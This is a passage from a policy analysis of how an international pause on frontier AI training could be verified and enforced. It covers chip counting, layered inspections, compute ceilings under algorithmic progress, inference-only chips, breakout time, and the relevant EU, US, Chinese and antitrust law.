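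These times assume that a secret project trains no more efficiently than today's developers, and they would shorten as training came to need less compute. They also assume that the project uses only one site. Several smaller sites could share a training run, though less efficiently, without any of them looking unusual. A government with a million missing chips could in theory match Grok 4's training compute in about two weeks if it could connect them all. So even a limit at the frontier would require an accurate chip count, although the count could miss far more chips than under the MIRI ceiling.

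### Six layers of checks

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using six layers of verification at once. Each layer is meant to cover the whole task on its own, from checking declared work to finding hidden sites, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they run | Skilled attackers may be able to break them | Not reliably |
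| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Not reliably |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers re-run samples of declared jobs | Measurements leave a margin of error | Not reliably |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal team may keep the secret | Yes |
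| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Employees may lie convincingly | Yes |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Yes |

Baker and colleagues do not count satellite images, financial audits or searches for undeclared sites as layers, because a determined government could get around them. These checks can still make cheating harder. A government that hid its data centre from satellites would need more builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might reveal it.

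The layers that rely on people can start soonest, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, not counting many of those who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should regularly meet inspectors in person, so that an employer or government cannot easily cut them off. Employees would also see some of their employer's declarations, so that they could report false ones.

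Six layers of verification may add less protection than their number suggests, because some of them could fail together. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project. If their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. But all three depend largely on the same employees, so a government could weaken all three at once by choosing a small group of loyal engineers and watching them closely. The combined chance of detection could then be much nearer 50%. AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a project, since automating research reduces the need for researchers. A technical layer would probably help more than another layer that relies on the same staff.

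Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet and nobody has tested them against a hostile government. They expect that skilled cheats could defeat the technical layers until there is much more research and testing.

### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They argue that this could verify a slowdown now, without any new inventions.

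The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question staff. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so a company would mostly have to share what it already collects. AI systems could search the logs and pass anything suspicious to a human inspector.

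Whole-lab inspection would let governments check compliance with rules that they couldn't check by counting chips or metering power. If an agreement restricted automated AI research, inspectors could look at the jobs that used the most compute and see what they were for. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision. If the agreement restricted post-training, inspectors could test how much a model had improved and see which skills the training data was meant to teach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research. It also covers research in secret organisations, the problem that whole-lab inspection does least to solve.

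To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the declared chips, then use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. They say this could be straightforward for large data centres. That is reasonable for a limit near the frontier but much too optimistic for a strict ceiling, because around a million chips may have no known owner and a thousand of them could break the MIRI limit in a month.

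Even inside a declared company, inspectors with full access might miss something important. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, yet for weeks it failed to understand the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Foreign inspectors would have just as much material to search, and might also face managers trying to mislead them. Still, a large training run would be far harder to hide from people who can see every job on the company's chips than from a satellite.

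### Trade secrets and military secrets

The main objection to whole-lab inspection is that inspectors would learn almost all of a developer's secrets. The most valuable are its models' weights and its training methods, and Chinese officials reading OpenAI's code would see at least the methods. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would also see a great deal, but they would not work for a rival government.

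Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal these secrets easily. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can hack the companies or recruit insiders. On this view, inspection would give governments official access to information that already leaks to them.

The reply is only partly convincing. Stolen information is usually incomplete and out of date, whereas inspectors would have legal, daily access to everything. The United States would also lose more than China, because it is ahead in AI. While a pause lasted, a country that kept the agreement could make only limited use of better training methods. But a country that was cheating could use them to get more out of its hidden chips, and if the pause collapsed, a country that had read its rival's code could catch up quickly. Inspections could therefore make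 an agreement riskier to join.

Military secrets may be a bigger obstacle. Baker and colleagues observe that governments have historically insisted that inspections not expose information that would seriously endanger their security, and have cared somewhat less about trade secrets. AI companies now hold both kinds. A model that is good at finding unknown flaws in software could leave a list of them in its logs, and a foreign inspector who read it could use them in an attack. Cloud companies also run computers for armed forces. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors could do their job without learning how to build a warhead.

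Some methods of inspection would reveal less. Baker and colleagues describe small, jointly guarded computing centres. The inspecting country would supply the machines and make sure nobody tampered with them, while the inspected country would control everything that left the building. Inspectors could test a model there and take away only a pass or fail result. Citizens of other countries could conduct the interviews. An international inspectorate might also seem less likely to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a large state's intelligence services.

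The United States and China have little experience of checking each other's AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent said in November 2026 that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of AI risks.

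Choussat and Khoja are right that governments could check declared companies without new technology, as long as they accept the loss of secrecy. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote in 2024 that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Governments that refuse such access could still agree to ban very large training runs. Inspectors could check that ban by counting chips, metering their power use and confirming that some were switched off, without reading anyone's code. But if Lifland's estimates are right, such a ban would achieve little on its own, and restricting other research as well would require inspectors to see much more.

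## How long would the limits hold, and when would a pause end?

Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, so a compute limit that rules out dangerous models when governments sign a treaty might allow such models a few years later.

### How fast would a fixed ceiling weaken?

Many algorithmic improvements work by avoiding wasted calculation. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only part of their network for each word they process. This example comes from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers.

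Estimates of the pace differ, partly because they measure different things. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range with sixfold at the top. Both figures measure the fall in the compute that a developer with the newest methods needs to match an earlier result. Estimates of 16- to 60-fold a year measure catch-up progress, or how quickly it becomes cheaper for followers to match something a leading model can already do.

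The table applies these rates to a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The last column assumes a secret site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can find, and shows how long it would need to match Grok 4 if it started two years into a pause.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 | Time for 10,000 H100s to match it, starting after two years |
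|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 5 months |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 6 weeks |
| 16-fold | 2.2 years | 6 days |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 10 hours |

People could keep using models at Grok 4's level during a pause, so matching Grok 4 would not defeat it. But the same progress would let small sites train stronger models. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy may have a "breakdown point", at which dangerous training runs become too small for governments to police.

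All these rates come from years of unrestricted research, when companies could try new methods on huge numbers of chips, so a pause would probably slow progress a good deal. The catch-up rates are the least likely to last, because followers would soon have no more advanced models to copy. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, models trained under the MIRI ceiling would take 15 years to reach Grok 4's level instead of 5.7. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues want to keep possible, would require progress to slow at least that much.

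### Lowering the ceiling

Governments could keep lowering the ceiling to make up for better algorithms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it. The panel would give new models a broad set of tests and lower the ceiling when a model reached a known score with less compute than before. Under a quick procedure of this kind, the European Commission can update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without the full approval of the European Parliament.

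The panel would always be somewhat late, because it could respond only to methods that somebody had used openly. A country that found a better method in secret would have strong reason to hide it. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could also veto a lasting cut to the limits, and might do so if its own companies were about to use the remaining room under them.

A lower ceiling also makes smaller groups of chips dangerous. At the realistic speed used earlier, 16 H100s need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the ceiling fell threefold a year for three years, the same chips could reach it in just over two months. To restore the five-year delay, inspectors would have to monitor every H100, and before long they would have to worry about gaming graphics cards too.

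A limit set near the frontier has further to fall before this happens. If negotiators started at 10^27 FLOP and cut the limit threefold every year, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six years.

### Restricting research

The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as training. The case for this is that few people can do the work. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates from the staff of the leading companies that they number in the hundreds or low thousands, and predicts that almost all of them would stop if the work became illegal. Governments could also require researchers to get an export licence before publishing certain results. A taboo among scientists might help too. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to a voluntary ban on some genetic experiments they thought too risky. Governments could also pay AI researchers to work on something else, as the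 United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

The website acknowledges that a ban would not stop everyone, and that the number of capable people could be far higher than its estimate, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. A bigger difficulty is that AI may be able to do the research. A pause would leave existing models in use, including OpenAI's automated "research intern", so a serious ban would have to cover what people ask these models to do. Inspectors inside a company could catch some violations, but they would not see someone running an open-weight model on privately owned hardware.

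However, researchers have to test most ideas to find out whether they work, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Limits on chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress even if some researchers ignored the ban. Nobody knows how large this slowdown would be, but it affects how long a pause could last more than the exact ceiling does.

Some object that the draft would restrict scientific freedom by making it a crime to teach or publish some computer science, even for people who don't intend to build anything dangerous. It could also hold back safety research, because researchers who learn how a model works often see how to improve it. Governments already keep some weapons research secret, but they fund and control most of that work, whereas AI methods come from companies and universities in many countries.

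*AI pause will likely backfire* puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium on AI research, since governments do not pause most new technologies. It also warns that the global institutions needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny. A government could reduce the harm to science by restricting only large experiments and leaving people free to write and teach, but useful ideas would then keep spreading.

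### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed building the limits into the chips. They call this a "hardwired pause". Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who describe a plan with three parts:

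1. Governments register nearly all existing chips that can train frontier models and check that nobody is using them for training.
2. Factories stop making such chips and produce inference-only chips instead.
3. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones come into service.

An inference-only chip is specialised for running finished models and restricts some of the operations needed for training. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits. Training means changing the weights, so such a chip cannot train anything. These chips already exist, but they are not very attractive to buyers because a newer model soon replaces the one built in. A pause would remove that drawback, but nobody could retrain a model to fix a flaw once its weights were part of the hardware.

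Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (published in English by Mint), say that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. The speed of those efficiency gains is very important. The table assumes that 10,000 old chips, each as fast as an H100, stay hidden for ten years. It shows how long they would then need to match Grok 4, or to do the equivalent of ten times its training.

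| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall over ten years | Time to match Grok 4 | Time for ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 6-fold | 8 months | 6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 25 days | 8 months |
| 3-fold | 59,000-fold | About 35 minutes | About 6 hours |

The limits could plausibly hold for a decade if the pause almost stops algorithmic progress, or if governments find nearly all the old chips. A decade is not plausible if algorithmic progress continues at recent rates. After ten years at those rates, even 16 hidden H100s could train a model to match Grok 4 in about two weeks, though many hidden chips would probably have broken down by then.

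The plan has an advantage over a ceiling on compute because it would slow algorithmic progress by depriving researchers of the chips they need for experiments. But Eichengreen and his co-authors would also allow scientific "preserves", sites under international control where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. Useful methods could leak from these sites to people with hidden chips. Developers could also improve approved models without retraining them, by giving them better tools or more time to work on each question.

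Fithian argues that cheating on the necessary scale would be very hard, because training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips and all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. This is a good argument about the early years of a pause, but it gets weaker as training runs shrink. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient algorithms could make cheating easier to hide, and that developers of approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be sure the other has stopped. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

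### Breakout time

No agreement can stop a government from expelling the inspectors and starting to train a forbidden system. Breakout time is how long that government would then need to build the system, and so how long others would have to respond. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers aimed to extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. It limited how much material Iran could start from and how fast Iran could enrich it. Iran agreed to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly ten tonnes to 300 kilograms, and its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also accepted limits on more advanced centrifuges.

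A proposal published before the US–China summit of September 2026 applies the same approach to an AI pause. A country's existing models, its chips and its algorithms would take the place of uranium, centrifuges and better centrifuges. Governments could then trade one limit against another, for example by allowing fewer chips in order to keep a more capable model in use.

Suppose a forbidden system would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, ten times as much as Grok 4. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could train it in less than three months. For a breakout time of one year, a country could have no more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents ready to use for training. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, the limit would fall to about 130,000 after one year and 44,000 after two.

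These limits are far below what American companies already own. The United States would have to disable most of its chips, divide them into small groups with slow connections, or replace them with inference-only chips. Replacement has a big advantage, because a country that left the agreement would have to manufacture new training chips before it could start training.

The September proposal recommends a breakout time of two to three years, so that even a bad estimate would probably leave governments a year to act. Its author believes AI that can improve itself without human help could be only one or two years away. If so, freezing AI at its present level would not be enough, and developers would have to delete the weights of their strongest models.

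Any estimate of breakout time for AI is a rough guess, and the true time could be much shorter. Physicists knew how much uranium Iran needed for a bomb, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI system would take. Each new model can also help to build the next, which has no parallel in uranium enrichment.

A long breakout time can shrink within a few years, as Iran's did. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In 2023 a senior US defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

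An AI agreement could become harder to sustain over time even if everyone complied. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that pause AI development while their computing capacity doubles every six months. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of cheating to catch up with the leader's paused position. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips. As the catch-up time shrank, each government would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to one of them.

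Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months, and joint safety research extends it to about 25. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, the agreement is not worthwhile even at the start. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the damage from exposing military secrets to inspectors, which would make monitoring more costly. But the model gives a good reason to limit the production of training chips as well as their use, because the growing stock of chips shortens the response time.

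### Who decides that a pause is over?

The MIRI draft would keep its limits until the United States and China agreed to relax them. This avoids a deadline at which training restarts whether or not anyone has solved alignment. But the draft does not define a test for safety, so either country could keep the limits in place for as long as it liked. A pause might well end with a frustrated government leaving the agreement.

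Finke recommends keeping the limits in place for a fixed period. At the start, governments would set up a new organisation, which would spend the period working out the conditions under which developers could safely continue. Those conditions would apply once the period ended. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

This plan would spare governments from choosing a safety test now, when nobody knows how to write a good one. Companies would also have less reason to rush to pass a test, because passing it early would not end the pause. But countries would be agreeing to conditions they had not seen, and companies would lobby the organisation to make those conditions easy to meet. The treaty would also have to settle what happened if its members could not agree. A country that wanted to race could simply block a decision if the limits lapsed automatically, as could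 one that wanted a permanent ban if they continued automatically.

Other plans rely more on dates or new rules. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which *Agreements Have a Clock* uses as its example, the United States and China would pause when AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests a simpler measure for the United States alone: requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers until the government has rules under which training could safely resume. Governments can write rules faster than scientists can solve alignment, so such a pause could be short.

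A fixed period seems easier to negotiate than an open-ended halt, because each government would know roughly what it was giving up, but it is riskier if alignment turns out to be hard. An agreement could combine parts of both plans by setting a minimum period and then keeping the limits in place unless both countries agreed to relax them. After the minimum period, though, it would require the same trust as MIRI's draft.

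### Would AI progress jump when the pause ended?

During a pause, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep having ideas. When the limits ended, developers could use the stored-up chips, known as a compute overhang, and the new ideas all at once. AI might then improve faster than it would have without a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and that the AI Futures Project has given a similar warning.

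How much training could jump when a pause ends depends on what the pause restricts. If the stock of chips doubled every six months, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, it would grow 64-fold in three years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, developers could do the equivalent of about 1,700 times as much training as before. If governments froze the number of training-capable chips and held algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year, developers could do only about 1.7 times as much.

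The higher number is probably too high even for a pause that restricted only training. Investors would have less reason to pay for new chips if nobody could use them to train better models, although demand for existing models would still justify buying some. A larger training run would also take months to plan and complete, so a 1,700-fold increase in compute would not raise capabilities overnight or in proportion.

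A pause may reduce overall risk even if progress is faster afterward, because safety researchers would have had more time to prepare. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress removes about seven times as much risk as it adds. A pause that begins more than about 13 months into that period increases risk, because people spend the extra year living with a more dangerous AI system. These results assume that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If going twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous, the faster progress after a pause would add more risk, and even an early pause could do harm.

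Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks a temporary pause could plausibly become indefinite. The longer it lasts, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities people will expect when it ends, so they may keep extending it out of fear. A government that had agreed to stop for only two years would not welcome that, though supporters of a decades-long halt might.

Governments could avoid both problems by raising the ceiling gradually. If they doubled it every three months, a 1,700-fold increase would take almost three years, and inspectors could test the new models at each step. This works only if the agreement stays in force while the limits rise. The risk of a sudden jump is greatest if the agreement collapses, because companies could then use every available chip at once.

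## What law could make private developers stop?

A treaty that capped training would reach private companies in four steps:

1. The state signs and ratifies the treaty.
2. Its legislature writes the treaty's limits into domestic law.
3. The law names an authority that can demand records, inspect sites and order a company to stop.
4. Prosecutors and courts punish companies that disobey.

In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, but only Congress can pass a law creating new crimes. Without such a law, the government might have promised China a pause that it could not fully enforce at home.

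### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best working model because it covers private companies as well as armies. Many of the chemicals it lists have ordinary uses. For example, manufacturers now make plastics with phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War.

Companies that handle large amounts of chemicals such as phosgene and thiodiglycol must report the amounts to their own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. For phosgene, companies must report from 30 tonnes a year, and the OPCW can send inspectors above 200 tonnes. For thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but is also an ingredient of mustard gas, the thresholds are 1 tonne and 10 tonnes. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and check that it is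 not making anything forbidden. A company may cover equipment or papers that would reveal trade secrets if it can satisfy the inspectors in another way.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years, and the US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

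Every member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the treaty forbids. American courts can imprison an offender for any number of years.

An AI pause could copy most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's system, applying it to data centres and measuring FLOP instead of tonnes, but it would have to take effect faster. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law 18 months later, and American companies made their first declarations only in 2000. During a delay that long, better algorithms would weaken any compute ceiling. AI companies would also resist harder. American chemical manufacturers supported the convention, which forbade almost nothing they wanted to sell, whereas a pause would stop AI companies from improving their main product.

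### Which legal tools would a pause need?

A pause law would need several tools, because each leaves a company some way out.

| Tool | Whom it binds | How a company might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training licence | The developer, before training starts | Split one run into several, or understate its size |
| Reporting duty | The developer, and perhaps its cloud provider | Interpret the definitions narrowly |
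| Control of chips and cloud access | Chip makers, sellers and cloud providers | Use chips it already owns, or rent through shell companies |
| Stop order | The developer and the data centre's operator | Ask a court to suspend the order |
| Fine | The company | Pay and carry on |
| Criminal penalty | The company and its staff | Claim that the breach was an accident |
| Personal liability | Senior executives | Leave the decision to someone junior |
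| Whistleblower protection | The employer, which may not retaliate | Confine the project to a few loyal people |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, which has to let them in | Restrict what they can see |

Licences work best alongside controls on computing. A developer can lie about the size of a training run, but its cloud provider knows how many chips the developer rents and for how long. The law could require both to report, and could count all the compute that goes into a model so that developers would gain nothing by splitting a run. The Center for AI Policy drafted an early US bill along these lines, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *RTFB*. The bill combined hardware monitoring with criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection.

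The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on a single unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

A stop order has to work quickly, because a large training run takes months and a company could finish one while fighting the order in court, which can take years. The order would therefore have to stay in force during an appeal, with a prompt hearing to protect the company from a mistaken or politically motivated official.

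Executives may claim that nobody told them about a forbidden training run. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. A pause law could make them sign a similar certificate listing every large training run.

Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report a crime. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises a draft federal bill for this limit, because an employee may see something dangerous that is legal. A pause would reduce the problem by making secret training illegal, but someone who saw a permitted model behaving dangerously would still need protection.

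Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors American regulators station inside large banks. But AI evaluators lack bank supervisors' legal powers and are there at the company's invitation. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

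Under a new Illinois law, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the companies the least trouble. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on the companies, and deciding what they may see.

### Would a fine be enough?

Suppose a pause law copies the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would be fined at most $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. If a forbidden model brought in an extra $5 billion of sales, half of it profit, the company would still be $1 billion better off after paying the fine. If regulators had only a 50% chance of catching the company, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, or 10% of revenue, to make cheating unprofitable on average.

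If a quarter of the company's sales were in the EU, exclusion from that market would cost it $12.5 billion a year in revenue, more than eight times the fine. But a company that expected superintelligence to make it richer than all its rivals might accept even that loss. To stop such a company, a government would need to cut off its supply of chips or threaten its executives with prison.

### Moving abroad, publishing the weights and staying small

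A company might move to a country outside the agreement. It could easily take its models, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive. Moving 100,000 chips is much harder, and a government could require an export licence for them. The government could also prosecute its own citizens for forbidden work abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for work on chemical weapons, but this would not cover foreign researchers who went home.

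Governments can also close their markets to companies that leave. According to European Commission guidance, EU rules on general-purpose models apply to anyone who offers one in the EU, wherever they are based. Losing access to the EU market would deter a company that wanted European customers, but not one that wanted a stronger model mainly for its own research.

The law has to apply to open-weight models before they are published, because nobody can recall the copies. After publication, controls on chips would still limit how much further other people could train the models. An American ban on publishing weights or research would face a free-speech challenge, because courts have treated some computer code as protected speech.

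Existing laws mostly exempt small companies. California's law places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Those thresholds would suit a limit near the frontier but not one as strict as MIRI's. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 hours, which would cost less than $2 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Many start-ups and universities could afford that. Under a strict ceiling, regulating the owners of chips would be more practical than regulating everyone who might train a model.

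### What European law allows

The EU has some of the strongest legal powers over AI developers. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

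Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that refuses can be fined.

These powers cover the supply of models, and the article does not expressly allow the Commission to stop training. It does let the Commission require measures against a serious risk, and the Commission might try to use that power on a model still in training for the European market. A model that a company trained in the United States and used only for its own research would probably fall outside the rules.

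The AI Office has started to use its powers. In late August it sent its first requests for information, covering security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that an inadequate answer can lead the office to evaluate the model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

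The office is still small for the job. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the office was hiring 38 more people, and that it can interview companies' staff and take confidential tips from whistleblowers. Political pressure may also restrain the office. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

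### What American law allows

Three states have laws on frontier AI: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois's also requires outside audits. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

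None of the three laws lets officials halt a training run. Bullock notes that a company can satisfy California's law with a very general document, and gives Musk's xAI as an example. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes.

A US state that tried to halt training might lose in court. An article in Lawfare argues that developers train one model for the whole country, so a state's rules on training would in effect apply in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that changed how farmers elsewhere kept pigs, but the article argues that AI is different. California could reply that many of the developers are in the state.

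On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock calls the legal authority for this potentially questionable and objects that Anthropic had no due process. ARI, an advocacy group, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. Export controls could also disrupt a training project by keeping foreign researchers out, but American staff could continue the work.

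Federal emergency powers are poorly suited to a pause. One law lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests, which suits chip exports better than domestic training. Another, the Defense Production Act, lets him direct how companies allocate scarce materials and facilities. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. A president could try to use the act to keep chips away from training, but Congress wrote it to increase production, and a court might reject its use to stop research. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

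Congress could remove the doubt by passing a new law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the pause or the bill's ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which means being dissolved, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

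The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor might argue that existing models qualify, so Congress would have to narrow the definition if it wanted to leave them in use. When Sanders and Casar presented the bill in September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass.

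A milder bill, the FRONTIER Act, has support from both parties. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, *Congress moves at tech pace* reported. It came from the draft that Bullock reviewed, which would have created a federal audit system and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock found the draft unclear about what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored the findings.

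Without a new law, a court order is the most direct way to halt training in the United States. On 12 November, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the companies' most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order against self-improving AI that OpenAI cannot show to be aligned.

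CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes how the nonprofits quote the companies' own executives on the danger. But judges are usually reluctant to stop a whole industry because of harm that has not yet happened, and may prefer to leave that decision to Congress. An order against OpenAI alone would also let its rivals continue.

### What Chinese law allows

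China's licensing rules apply to AI services offered to the public rather than to training. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exclude research and development of AI that is not offered to the public.

The Chinese government has other ways to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The government could probably stop a training run just as fast. But foreign governments would find an informal instruction harder to check than a published law, so an agreement might have to require China to pass one.

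### Why can't companies simply agree to slow down?

In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint plan, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing AI. Such a plan might break federal law, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and agreements to limit output are a classic example.

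Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat an agreement between developers in two ways. If its only purpose is to restrict output, the agreement is illegal whatever the reason for it, so a safety argument is unlikely to help. If it is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies would therefore face less legal risk if they researched safety together and each set its own timetable, but then none could count on the others to slow down.

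Some lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. But the same article describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An American exemption would not protect companies from a similar case in Europe.

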